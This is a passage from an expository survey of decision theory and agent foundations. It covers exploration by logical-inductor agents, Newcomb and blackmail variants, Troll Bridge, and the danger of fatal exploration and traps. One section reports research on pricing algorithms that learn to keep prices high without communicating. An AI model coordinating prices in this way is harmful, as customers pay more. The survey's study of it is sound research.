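Exploring with the self-referential sentence Sₙ doesn't force this result, but it also doesn't give the agent the evidence it needs. The agent never sees a full box on a round when it will explore by taking both, so nothing tests its estimate of what taking both would pay. A rich trader can again set that estimate at no cost. If the trader bets that taking both when the box is full would be disastrous, the agent takes one box and earns nearly $1,000 a round. If the trader bets that it would pay very well, the agent would take both, so it sees a full box only when it is about to explore by taking one.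 With ε = 0.05, it then earns about $120 a round. In both cases the market is almost certain that the agent takes one box when it sees a full one, although the second agent's program would usually take both.

In Newcomb's problem with opaque boxes, a player who randomizes can see what follows from each choice, even if the predictor is always right. Leslie (1991) imagines a player who has faced the problem 20,000 times, often choosing as randomly as possible, while the predictor has foreseen every choice. With glass boxes, though, the predictor's forecast determines what the player sees before acting, so some combinations of observation and action never occur.

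### Refusing blackmail for a bad reason

The result that LICDT learns to pay in XOR Blackmail depends on the assumption that the agent keeps trying both paying and refusing when it receives the letter. Demski later found that under ε-chicken the agent mostly refuses if the disaster is much rarer than exploration.

Suppose the disaster has a probability of 0.001 and ε is 0.05. If the agent would pay on 5 percent of rounds, it would receive a letter and pay on about 5 percent of rounds, and receive a letter because of a disaster on only about 0.1 percent. It would therefore pay in response to about 98 percent of its letters. As the market learned this, the probability of refusing would fall below ε, and the rule would make the agent refuse. These effects balance when the agent would pay on about 1.9 percent of rounds. On the other 98 percent, the blackmailer foresees a refusal and writes only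 if there is a disaster.

The agent now loses about 0.02 a round to the blackmailer, whereas an agent that always pays loses nearly 1. But it refuses only because it is very confident it will pay. Demski concludes that ε-chicken works very badly with perfect predictors, especially those that predict what the agent does after a particular observation, and that other ways of exploring do only a little better.

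### Penalties for randomizing

A predictor that can't foresee how a coin will land may still foresee that the agent will toss it. In a note to his 1969 paper, Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the player to randomize, for example by flipping a coin or by letting the color of the next object they see decide.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calls this restriction unmotivated. He compares it to a rule that the box stays empty if the player uses logarithms while deliberating. But his example shows why one might want such a restriction. Suppose half of all players take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the groups apart, but can't foresee the random draws, is right 80 percent of the time. A player who has settled on 0.8 can work out that the predictor expects one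 box, so the box is full whatever the draw, and the player's final choice is no evidence of whether it is full. An exploring agent is in the same position when the predictor knows its habits but can't foresee its exploration steps.

Neal mentions two other ways to treat players who randomize. One counts a forecast of one-boxing as correct if the player takes one box with probability *p* of at least one half. Another, from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, has the predictor fill the box with probability *p*. With the standard prizes, average payoffs under the three rules are:

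| Rule for the opaque box | Always one box | One box with p = 0.975 | One box with p just over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty if the player randomizes | $1,000,000 | $25 | About $500 |
| Full if p is at least one half | $1,000,000 | $1,000,025 | About $1,000,500 |
| Full with probability p | $1,000,000 | $975,025 | About $500,500 |

The middle column shows a habitual one-boxer that explores with ε = 0.05. It loses almost all of its payoff under Nozick's rule and about 2.5 percent under Aaronson's, and it gains slightly under the threshold rule. Aaronson's rule preserves the original conflict between EDT, which recommends *p* = 1, and CDT, which recommends *p* = 0. Demski's version of Newcomb's problem also uses this rule. Neal worries that the predictor may be right only half the time under Aaronson's rule.

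The penalty does more damage in a problem where randomizing would otherwise be the best defense. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each, of which a buyer may take at most one. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and she is right 75 percent of the time. A buyer who takes a box finds money with probability 0.25, so he loses 25 cents on average. A buyer who follows CDT still buys, because he knows that at least one box is full. He must therefore assign at least one of them a probability of one half or more of containing money, which makes that box worth at least $1.50 to him.

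A coin that the seller can't predict rescues the buyer. If he lets it choose the box, he finds money at least half the time and gains 50 cents or more on average. The seller can respond by filling neither box when she predicts that he will randomize. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the decision to consult a coin should be as predictable as any other decision. No option is then ratifiable:

- A buyer who is confident of taking one particular box expects the other to be the better buy.
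- A buyer who is confident of tossing the coin expects both boxes to be empty, so he would rather keep his dollar.
- A buyer who is confident of taking neither expects both to be full, so he would rather take one.

Bell and colleagues' guarantee of a ratifiable policy doesn't apply here, because it requires the environment to respond continuously to the policy. The seller's penalty violates this requirement, since the seller can leave both boxes empty if the agent has even a tiny probability of taking the other box.

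Even without a penalty, the source of the randomness matters. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers a version of the offer in which the predictor simulates an exact copy of the agent. The best policy is to randomize between the boxes if the agent and the copy can draw independently, and to take neither box if their draws always agree. Pseudorandom exploration falls under the second case, because a copy that runs the same program on the same inputs explores on the same rounds.

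### Whether such problems are fair tests

Critics of these problems object that a decision theory should be judged by the choices it recommends, not by how an agent arrives at them. If a predictor may pay agents according to how they decide, someone can design a problem in which any chosen decision process wins. For example, the predictor could leave the box empty for everyone who uses evidential decision theory, and we would learn nothing about that theory from the result.

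One critic compares this to a mathematics exam that deducts points for crossings-out. A sensible student does the rough work elsewhere and copies out a clean version. The working handed in is then part of the answer, and the process that produced it goes unexamined. On this view, the predictor should forecast only the agent's action or, if the agent randomizes, draw a limited number of samples from its probabilities. The payoff would then change continuously with those probabilities, so a ratifiable policy would exist.

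The reply is that an agent that can set its own probabilities chooses among them just as another agent chooses among actions, so a predictor that responds to those probabilities is responding to the agent's behavior. People can sometimes tell that an opponent will randomize, and an agent that loses money to them suffers a real loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that anyone who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly, so a theory for such programs can't assume that they are unpredictable.

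They also accept part of the objection. Every decision theory does worse than some rival in a problem that rewards people merely for using the rival, so no theory can be expected to earn the most in every problem. They apply a weaker test, which CDT fails. The buyer can walk away and lose nothing, but CDT tells him to take an offer on which he will lose money on average. This case answers the complaint about decrees better than Newcomb's problem does, because in Newcomb's problem the two-boxer can say that he never had a chance at the million.

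It seems reasonable to separate how often an exploring agent takes an action from why it takes that action on a given round. Nozick's rule heavily penalizes an agent that one-boxes with probability 0.975, but the rule can be stated entirely in terms of that probability. A problem that rewards the same action differently when an exploration step caused it, as Troll Bridge does, depends on the agent's internal workings. Demski excluded such problems from his conjecture about LIEDT and LICDT for this reason. The boundary remains disputed. In a comment on jaek's *Thoughts from a Two Boxer* (2019), Vaniver calls it one of his biggest open questions in decision theory.

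Judging agents by regret doesn't settle the dispute. In Demski's version of Newcomb's problem, a habitual one-boxer has a regret of 1 per round, while a habitual two-boxer has no regret but earns almost nothing. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) criticizes regret as a standard of rationality because, in some problems, it favors a policy that lowers the agent's actual reward just to make untaken actions worth less.

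### An opponent that imitates the agent

Garrabrant's prisoner's dilemma against an imitator shows how exploration can teach an agent to give up cooperation. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, study a game that supplies convenient numbers. Two players each have $2 and can keep it or invest it in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor *g* between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally, whoever paid in. If *g* is 1.8, a player receives:

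| | Other player invests | Other player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Player invests (cooperates) | $3.60 | $1.80 |
| Player keeps (defects) | $3.80 | $2.00 |

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the imitator cooperates with the same probability as the agent but doesn't foresee when the agent will explore. An agent that habitually cooperates earns about $3.56 a round. After exploration leads it to defect and the imitator follows, it earns about $2.04 a round. The agent compares cooperating and defecting accurately throughout, since defecting pays 20 cents more whatever the imitator does.

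An opponent that foresaw exploration would instead defect whenever the agent did. The agent would then find that defecting earns $2.00 and cooperating earns $3.60, so it would keep cooperating.

### Exploring learners that play each other

Two ordinary reinforcement learners don't always end up defecting, even though neither can influence the other's current move. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated pairs of ε-greedy Q-learners in this game with ε = 0.1. The learners had no memory of past moves and couldn't punish each other. They settled on mutual defection only when *g* was low. When *g* was high, they cooperated most of the time, with occasional spells of defection.

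The cause is that each learner updates its two values at different speeds. With ε = 0.1, it takes its preferred action on 95 percent of rounds and so updates that action's value 19 times as often as the other's. A cycle runs as follows:

1. While both players cooperate, each learns that cooperating is worth $3.60 or a little less.
2. Occasional exploration shows that defecting against a cooperator pays $3.80. The value of defection slowly rises until one player prefers it.
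3. The other player soon finds that defecting is its best response, and both now defect.
4. They update the value of defection on almost every round, so it falls quickly toward what mutual defection pays.
5. They rarely try cooperating, so its value stays close to what it was when both cooperated. Cooperation soon looks better again, and both return to it.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. The players explore independently, but their estimates become correlated because each player's reward depends on both players' actions. In the five-and-ten problem, too little evidence about an untaken action preserves an underestimate of its value, but here it preserves an overestimate of cooperation's value during the spells of defection, and this overestimate raises the players' earnings.

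To analyze the cycle, they replaced the random updates with a smooth average motion, which is accurate when updates are small and frequent, and assumed that both players start with the same values. They proved that the players always end up defecting if ε is at least

1 − √((2 − g) / g).

Below this level, some starting values lead to defection and others to the mixture of cooperation and defection. The critical ε is about 0.18 for *g* = 1.2 and 2/3 for *g* = 1.8. With ε = 0.1, the paper's formula for the mixture implies that the players prefer cooperation about 86 percent of the time when *g* is 1.2 and 99 percent when it is 1.8. More exploration can end the coupling, but at ε = 2/3 each player would still cooperate on a third of rounds by chance.

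Updating both actions at the same speed works better. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that learners that do this end up playing only undominated strategies, which in this game means defecting. A learner can update this way if it observes or can infer the reward that the action it didn't take would have given.

### Pricing algorithms

Cooperation benefits the players, but if they are firms setting prices, their customers pay more. Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that Q-learning programs in a simulated market learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. The programs could condition on past prices, and they learned to punish a competitor's price cut and then gradually return to high prices. Calvano and colleagues argued that high prices alone don't prove collusion, since badly designed algorithms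 might charge them by mistake. Banchio and Mantegazza's result explains how such mistakes can last.

They apply it to simulations by John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes, in which pricing algorithms learned to charge the same high price, and prove that coupling can sustain such prices without punishment. This is a problem for competition policy because the firms need not intend to collude. Asker and colleagues found that giving the algorithms information about demand changed their prices. Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz found that extra feedback restored competition in first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid.

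Pricing algorithms can reach high prices without exploring at random. In 2021, Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai found high prices with algorithms that use the upper confidence bound method, which follows a fixed rule. According to Banchio and Mantegazza, coordination between the algorithms' experiments sustained those prices. If two sellers always test a high price together, neither learns how a high price sells against a low one.

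Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) uses simulations to study coupling between players that explore at different rates, which the exact formula for equal rates doesn't cover. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) also finds that independent experiments can produce correlated behavior, but by a different mechanism. It warns that smooth approximations miss the random episodes that keep recurring in simulations, so the limit of the average motion may poorly predict the prices customers face. Because these studies use models and simulated markets, their evidence better supports claims about what simple learners can do than about how often real firms' software does it.

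### Where being unpredictable pays

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a dollar from the other if the coins match and loses a dollar if they differ. A player who shows each side half the time, unpredictably, breaks even on average against any opponent. Occasional exploration doesn't guarantee this, because an agent with ε = 0.05 still shows its preferred side 97.5 percent of the time, and an opponent who knows its preference wins an average of 95 cents a round.

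A logical inductor can mix evenly between heads and tails without a random number generator. Demski describes a game of this kind between an agent and an equally able opponent. If the agent leaned toward heads, it would expect the opponent to anticipate this and would lean toward tails instead. It ends up knowing that it is equally likely to choose either side, but not which one it will choose.

Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that people are often more predictable than this. By October 2020, an online rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against human visitors and won 61 percent more often than it lost. Even if their seller predicts correctly only 51 percent of the time, she can profit from a CDT buyer by putting between $2.00 and about $2.04 in the box she expects him to leave.

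Random choice also helps in Death in Damascus. If Death can't foresee a coin toss but foresees any other choice, an EDT agent would pay nearly 5, half the value of escaping, to use the coin. *Dicing with death*, a blog post about an argument by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, explains why CDT has more trouble with even a small fee. Once the agent is certain that it will toss the coin, it believes that Death is equally likely to be in either city, so it would rather go straight to Aleppo and save the fee. But if it were certain of going to Aleppo, it would prefer Damascus, and vice versa, so no choice is stable.

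All of this depends on the predictor being unable to foresee the agent's random draws. Suppose an agent says zero or one, and gains 3 if a predictor guesses wrong and loses 1 if the predictor guesses right. An agent that believes its random draws are unpredictable expects to gain 1 a round by randomizing. If the predictor can foresee nearly every draw, the agent loses almost 1 a round, and it will keep randomizing unless it can learn from its losses that its belief is false.

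## Troll Bridge: when the safeguard itself is punished

An agent comes to a bridge with a troll underneath. Crossing is worth 10 and staying is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. Bad reasons include a contradiction in the agent's logic, the chicken rule and an exploration step. The troll therefore punishes the safeguards that give an agent sensible beliefs about actions it doesn't take.

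Demski presents the problem in *Troll Bridge* and credits the results to Eisenstat. Eisenstat's counterexample to the conjecture about proof lengths, which uses a risky action, is the same problem without the bridge. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* mentions another counterexample, which Fallenstein pointed out. In it, a good action is worth 10, or nothing if there is a proof that the agent won't take it. A safe action is worth 5, and an agent that reasons by proof takes it.

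In the purely logical version of Troll Bridge, the bridge explodes if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and it doesn't cross. Demski accepts this decision, because an agent that relies on proof can't prove that its own logic is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. He objects to the agent's reasoning, because it proves that crossing would blow up the bridge when it should arguably be uncertain, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

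### How the agent proves that the bridge will explode

An agent that weighs probabilities could treat the bridge as an ordinary risk. If it were 99 percent sure of crossing safely, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. Demski shows that an agent with the probability-zero chicken rule refuses anyway. The agent and its payoffs are:

```
Agent:
    if P(cross) = 0: cross
    if P(stay) = 0: stay
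    otherwise: take the action with the higher expected utility,
               and stay if the two are equal

Payoff:
    if the agent stays: 0
    if it crosses because P(cross) = 0: −10
    if it crosses for any other reason: +10
```

The agent gives probability zero to anything its logic refutes. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose B is provable.
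2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. Because of step 1, the agent gives probability zero to crossing and getting anything other than −10. If crossing has a positive probability, its expected utility is therefore −10.
4. Staying is worth 0, so the agent didn't cross because crossing had the higher expected utility.
5. The only other line of the program that makes it cross is the first, so P(cross) was zero.
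6. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
7. So if B is provable, B is true.

This whole argument can be carried out in the agent's logic, which therefore proves B by Löb's theorem. The agent then values crossing at −10 and does not cross. If its logic is sound, the chicken rule never makes it cross, so the troll never destroys the bridge.

The size of the loss hardly matters, because step 4 requires only that an explosion is worse than staying. Suppose the agent lost 0.000001 in an explosion instead of 10. Crossing would then be worthwhile even if the chance of a safe crossing were just above 1 in 10 million. The agent still refuses, because it is certain that crossing would cause an explosion.

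Small changes to the agent don't help much. If the agent crosses when the two expected utilities are equal, Demski makes the troll also punish crossings that result from a tie, and the same proof applies. He gives the same reply to a commenter who suggests making crossing the proof-based agent's default action. Even if the troll weren't changed, he would find it worrying if an agent's good sense depended on its default action.

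The proof also assumes that the agent's beliefs already reflect everything its logic can prove, but Demski argues that the agent only has to respect the proofs it finds, and eventually find this one. A commenter objects that an agent with a limited search might cross before finding the proof, which would break the argument. Demski replies that Critch's version of Löb's theorem for limited reasoners should cover this case with some extra assumptions, though a limited search is not guaranteed to find the right proof.

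The chicken rule works in the five-and-ten problem because taking the ten pays 10 whatever the agent's reason for taking it. If the agent could prove that the ten pays nothing, the rule would make it take the ten and get 10, which contradicts the proof. At the bridge, the rule would make the agent cross and get −10, which agrees with B, so the rule supplies a step in the false argument against crossing instead of blocking it.

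Demski compares the problem to *Smoking Lesion*, a standard objection to evidential decision theory (EDT). In that problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. On the usual account, an EDT agent doesn't smoke because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Similarly, the agent at the bridge treats crossing as evidence that something is wrong with its logic. Both agents judge an action as if they had observed it rather than chosen it, by adding it to what they know and seeing what follows.

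### Crossing at random

A designer might make the agent sometimes cross at random so that it can see the bridge hold. The troll in this version treats exploration as a bad reason to cross, so it blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses on an exploration step. Demski also gives the exploring agent the probability-zero rule and lets it play many rounds.

The agent again supposes that B is provable for some round and that it crosses on that round. It would then know that crossing leads to a worse outcome than staying, so its reason for crossing can't be that crossing looked better. It must have crossed because it was exploring or because P(cross) was zero, and in both cases the bridge explodes. So if B is provable, B is true, and by Löb's theorem the agent proves B.

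This refusal greatly reduces the agent's reward. Suppose the agent explores with probability 0.05, and when it explores, it tosses a coin to decide whether to cross. If it always crosses when not exploring, it earns an average of 0.95 × 10 − 0.025 × 10 = 9.25 a round. If it always stays when not exploring, it loses an average of 0.25 a round, because it crosses only when exploring, and the troll punishes those crossings.

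Demski claims that an exploring agent built on a logical inductor also ends up refusing to cross. It might cross for a long time, collect 10 in almost every round and apparently learn that the bridge is safe, then find the proof against crossing and stop. This would be a striking failure, because crossing had worked hundreds of times. But Demski omits the proof of this claim, saying only that it is a little more complicated than the earlier one, so the claim has less support than the others.

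Paul Christiano had already questioned an earlier form of the argument in a comment on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017). He asked what would happen if a trader with 90 percent of the market's initial wealth traded to make the agent cross. Demski replied that if the market becomes certain of a statement as soon as it is proved, the proof would immediately wipe out that trader's wealth. He expected a similar result if the market came to believe theorems quickly but not immediately, though he conceded that this difference might block the argument.

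### A market that can resist the proof

The argument depends on a link between proving B and refusing to cross. In a standard logical inductor, traders provide this link because they can bet without limit on published theorems. If B had a proof, such bets would quickly move the price, and the agent would stop crossing deliberately and cross only when exploring, which would make B true.

Limiting each trader's purchases according to its wealth weakens this link. Even if a proof of B were published, traders who believed it might be unable to buy enough shares to change the agent's decision. The agent could then cross deliberately and arrive safely, so B could be provable but false. Since B's provability no longer implies B, Löb's theorem no longer produces a proof of it. Because the agent would disbelieve a proof of B, the proof never appears and the agent can cross.

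This lets the agent cross but doesn't ensure that it will. One construction sets payoffs of 1 for a safe crossing, 0.5 for staying and 0 for an explosion, and adds a rich trader, the *enforcer*, that bets on safe crossings. The enforcer buys whenever the price of a safe crossing, conditional on crossing, falls below 51 cents, and it is willing to spend its whole budget before the price falls to 50.5 cents. It starts only once the market's estimate for staying is permanently within half a cent of 50 cents. After that, as long as the enforcer's budget lasts, crossing looks better than staying, and the agent crosses on every round without exploration.

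The other traders can push the price down only by selling contracts to the enforcer for at most 51 cents each. Each contract is worth $1 after a deliberate crossing and nothing after an exploratory one. With ε = 0.05, the enforcer gains an average of about 45 cents per contract (0.95 × $0.49 − 0.025 × $0.51). The cap stops the other traders from overwhelming the enforcer with one enormous trade before the results come in.

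A lemma in the construction limits the combined trades of all the other traders to about 7 shares plus whatever they have won from the enforcer. If the enforcer starts with $1,000,000, the other traders would have to win about half of it before they could match its trades. To do that, if they staked as much as possible each time and learned each result before betting again, they would need about 28 exploratory crossings in a row, and only about 1 crossing in 39 is exploratory.

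This makes it very likely that the enforcer stays ahead, but it isn't a proof, because the traders can vary their bets in other ways. The construction relies on an unproved extension of *gambler's ruin*, the result that a gambler who keeps playing an unfavorable game eventually goes broke. The extension says that, however the gambler bets, they will almost certainly never catch up with a much richer opponent. The construction also assumes that news of explosions doesn't tend to reach the market before news of safe crossings. Otherwise the enforcer might run out of money before its winning bets were settled.

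Even if the missing step holds, the designer has to know that crossing is the better action and fund a trader to support it. The construction would show that a market can pass Troll Bridge while keeping most of the useful properties of a logical inductor, but not that a market would learn to cross without such help.

Demski raises a broader objection in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021). An agent whose beliefs follow its proofs only loosely may block the argument by luck. But traders who know the theorems can profit from loose beliefs, so by every usual standard for good beliefs, the agent should tighten them. In Troll Bridge, tightening them makes the agent's decision much worse. No general principle about belief explains why the agent should keep its beliefs loose, so Demski looks for a solution in which the agent becomes certain of whatever it proves. He still thinks the looser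 approach is worth studying, especially if someone finds a better reason for it.

### Reinforcement learners at the bridge

An ordinary reinforcement learner doesn't reason about proofs, so this argument can't stop it from crossing. The troll can still blow up the bridge whenever the learner crosses in an exploration step. Suppose an ε-greedy learner starts with a value of −1 for crossing and 0 for staying. It crosses only when exploring, so however often it explores, it gets −10 for each crossing and never learns that a deliberate crossing would earn a reward of 10.

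A learner that starts with a value of +1 for crossing crosses deliberately, gets 10 and usually keeps crossing. But with ε = 0.05, about 1 in 39 such learners makes its first crossing in an exploration step and gets −10. If that −10 replaces its starting value, it never crosses deliberately.

Demski considers this a different problem because the outcome depends on the learner's starting estimate. The logical agent refuses to cross regardless of its initial beliefs, even if it was nearly certain that its logic was consistent. He would not object to an agent that stayed off the bridge because it thought its logic was probably inconsistent.

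The learner's failure becomes just as certain if the troll also punishes any crossing that a record of safe crossings doesn't support. No learner can then build such a record, because its first crossing always fails. But Demski sees nothing wrong with a learner avoiding a bridge that explodes every time it tries to cross. In the original problem, the agent seems able to cross safely if it decided to, whereas this troll leaves the learner no safe way across.

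*Musings on Exploration* argues that the original problem is unfair too, because a troll can target almost any method of exploration. If an agent adds a bonus for the information an action would provide, the troll can blow up the bridge whenever that bonus is large. A person could fail in the same way if the troll punished the thought of trying something unusual to see what happens. The post at first exempts Thompson sampling because it has no separate exploration step. After a commenter points out that Thompson sampling also randomizes, the author suggests a troll that punishes crossing whenever it isn't the agent's highest-ranked action. Since experiments are essential for learning about causes, the post concludes that we shouldn't expect good results where the environment sabotages them.

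This objection is strong when the agent learns only from experiments that the troll spoils. It is weaker against the version with the probability-zero rule, because the rule never makes a sound agent cross, so the troll never acts. The agent misses the reward of 10 because of what it proves about a crossing that never happens.

### Whether the agent is making a mistake

Some commenters on *Troll Bridge* defend the agent. One restates its reasoning in the purely logical version: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is good, so I have proved my logic consistent, which means my logic is inconsistent and the bridge will explode. This seems sensible for an agent that acts only on proof, and Demski says he could come to accept it.

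He rejects the defense for the agent that uses probabilities, because that agent could cross as a calculated risk. Its only reason to think crossing would be foolish is the argument that ends with the bridge exploding. He compares the agent to a chess player who sees that endangering the queen forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so the move must be bad.

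A commenter replies that a player whose skill varies from day to day might reasonably treat a strange move as a sign of a bad day. Demski concedes this and says the agent's reasoning would make sense if it were like that player's. But he argues that the reasoning is circular if the move looks foolish only because the player expects to follow it with foolish moves. The agent at the bridge has no independent sign that crossing is foolish, so the circular case seems the better comparison.

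Another commenter says the agent's conclusion would be right for an outside observer. Someone who knows the program and sees the agent step onto the bridge should infer that something has gone wrong and expect an explosion. But the agent is still deciding and should consider only the effects of crossing. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, Eisenstat similarly objects to reasoning backward from an action to its cause, but adds that researchers don't yet have a good way to avoid this when reasoning about logical facts.

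The most radical defense accepts that the agent controls whether arithmetic is consistent. If the agent's program implies that it won't cross and it crosses anyway, arithmetic has proved something false. Demski doesn't find this absurd in principle, but he does find it absurd for the agent to be certain of an explosion just because it has come to believe there will be one. He also points out that agents who reason this way do badly.

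### Giving up the rule or changing what it protects

Demski considers dropping the chicken rule but thinks this would do too much harm. Without it, the agent is again vulnerable to spurious proofs like those in the five-and-ten problem, which are much more common than trolls. Replacing the rule may also fail, because researchers can often design a variant of Troll Bridge that defeats the replacement. They originally devised the problem to defeat proof-length counterfactuals, which generalize the chicken rule.

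An agent might instead use the rule to reason about its options, then decide not to follow it in cases like Troll Bridge. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* finds this somewhat plausible but compares the decision to transparent Newcomb. How well the agent can reason when it finds no proof of its own action depends partly on what it would do if it found one.

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* suggests that the agent could also stop thinking before it finds the harmful proof. Demski replies that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its other beliefs are still poor. The commenter also proposes letting the agent return to an earlier state of belief after finding the proof. Demski objects that if it returns to exactly the same state, it will follow the same reasoning again. If something tells it to take a different path, that change may reveal what it was meant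 to forget.

Another option is to accept the failure. Demski admits that Troll Bridge may be too hard, and that a hostile superintelligence setting such a trap isn't one of his main worries. He values the problem mainly as a test of theories about what would happen if an agent acted differently. The failure therefore gives little reason to expect trouble in practice, but it shows that the chicken rule doesn't always give an agent correct beliefs about actions it rejects.

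Demski's preferred solution in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* keeps the agent's trust in proofs but has it choose using a separate estimate of what each action would cause, which isn't calculated from conditional probabilities. Suppose both the conditional and causal estimates are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. If the agent then assumes that B is provable, the conditional estimate for crossing falls to −10, but the causal estimate can stay at 10. The agent would then cross deliberately and get 10, so the argument for B fails at step 4. Since B has no proof, the conditional estimate never actually falls, and the two estimates continue to agree.

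Demski argues that the two estimates should agree in real situations, because a bettor could exploit an agent whose estimates differed there. He allows them to differ only in hypothetical situations, such as the supposition that B is provable. The troll could punish any agent whose estimates might differ. But ordinary EDT agents already refuse to cross, so no agent could then cross safely, and refusing would no longer be a mistake.

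The remaining problem is to make the two estimates agree without forcing them to be equal. In an ordinary logical inductor, a proof of B makes shares in "the agent crosses and the bridge holds" worthless, so the price of the usual conditional contract follows the proof. One possible solution, which Demski would like to develop, is a contract whose price depends on what happens when the agent actually crosses, so that a trader who bet on an explosion would lose money each time the bridge held. He expects that such an agent will still need the chicken rule, but it could also cross because the contracts favored crossing, and that possibility would block the proof. He had not worked out the details when he published the idea.

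## When one trial can be ruinous

Exploration can ruin an agent even when no troll punishes it. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant describes an obvious problem with his exploration rule. Taking a bad action with probability ε could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions.

Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action and a fatal one, and already prefers the safe one. It takes the fatal action only when it explores, which means picking either action with equal probability. If it explores with probability ε = 0.01 in each round, it survives a round with probability 0.995 and survives 1,000 rounds with probability 0.995^1000, or about 0.7 percent.

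Letting exploration fade like 1/t doesn't save the agent. Its probability of surviving T rounds is then

(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/6) × ... × (1 − 1/(2T)) ≈ 1/√(πT),

which tends to zero. Half of these agents die on the first round, when ε is 1. Starting the schedule at 1/101 instead raises survival over 1,000 rounds from 1.8 to about 30 percent, but survival still tends to zero.

| ε on round t | Survives 1,000 rounds | Survives 1,000,000 rounds | Survives forever |
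|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7% | Practically 0 | 0 |
| 1/t | 1.8% | 0.06% | 0 |
| 1/t² | 36% | 36% | 36% |

With ε = 1/t², 36 percent of agents survive forever, but only because exploration fades out before they try the fatal action. If the designer makes ε a hundred times smaller, 99.2 percent survive, again because they never try it. If the action were instead harmless and better than the other one, the same percentage would never find out.

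If trials are independent, a schedule guarantees unlimited evidence about an action only when the probabilities of trying it add up to infinity. An agent following such a schedule is certain to try a fatal action eventually. Making each trial less dangerous only delays the agent's death. If the action kills once in 1,000 trials and ε stays at 0.01, the agent has a 99.5 percent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, but only a 0.7 percent chance of surviving a million.

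### Traps

Death is one example of a *trap*, a state that the agent can't leave and in which it loses reward forever. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy 2019) gives an example with two possible worlds. In one, action *a* gives a reward of 1 every round, while action *b* leads to a state with no reward forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. The agent doesn't know which world it is in when it chooses its first action. If it takes *a* with probability *p*, it falls into the trap with probability 1 − *p* in the first world and *p* in the second. At least one of these probabilities is half or more, so in at least one world the agent loses at least half of its future reward on average, whatever its learning rule.

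Theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that the environment has no traps, as Singh and colleagues did, or that someone regularly returns the agent to the start. Others measure regret only from the agent's current position, so a trapped agent has no further regret once none of its options is better than what it does. Kosoy points out that algorithms with good guarantees of this kind for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

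*On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) defines an environment as *recoverable* if the agent can still reach the best long-run average reward after any finite series of actions. An agent that knows only that it is in one of a countable list of recoverable environments can come arbitrarily close to that average again and again.

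To keep earning the best average reward, an agent that keeps exploring must be able to recover quickly from its mistakes, which is impossible after a fatal action. If repairing *k* rounds of mistakes took another *k* rounds, the agent could lose a fixed share of its reward forever. In a *value-stable* environment, an agent that acts badly for *k* rounds and then learns how the environment works can catch up with one that acted perfectly from the start, except for a loss that becomes negligible compared with *k*. Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any countable list of value-stable environments, one policy achieves the best average reward in all of them.

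### An agent that tries everything

The survival calculation assumed random exploration, but choosing experiments more carefully doesn't remove the danger. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study *asymptotically optimal* agents. In every environment a computer could simulate, such an agent eventually does as well as possible from the situation it is in by then. This is a weak standard, since even a trapped agent can meet it.

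Cohen and colleagues assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever. They prove that any event then either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent, so that it never again has a recognizable opportunity to cause the event. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, as they put it, incapacitated. The main step shows that the agent must try every plan infinitely often:

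1. Suppose the agent has endless opportunities to carry out some plan but tries it only ten times.
2. Imagine another environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the eleventh try, and then pays the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent never makes the eleventh try, so it has the same experiences in both environments and acts the same in both.
4. In the imagined environment, it keeps passing up a heaven that it could reach. It therefore falls short of the best possible result by a fixed amount, again and again.
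5. An asymptotically optimal agent can't do this in any computable environment, so it must keep trying the plan.

If each try has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving *n* tries is at most 0.99ⁿ, which tends to zero as *n* grows. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent explores, so it also covers a version of Thompson sampling for general environments. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out for certain without taking the risk.

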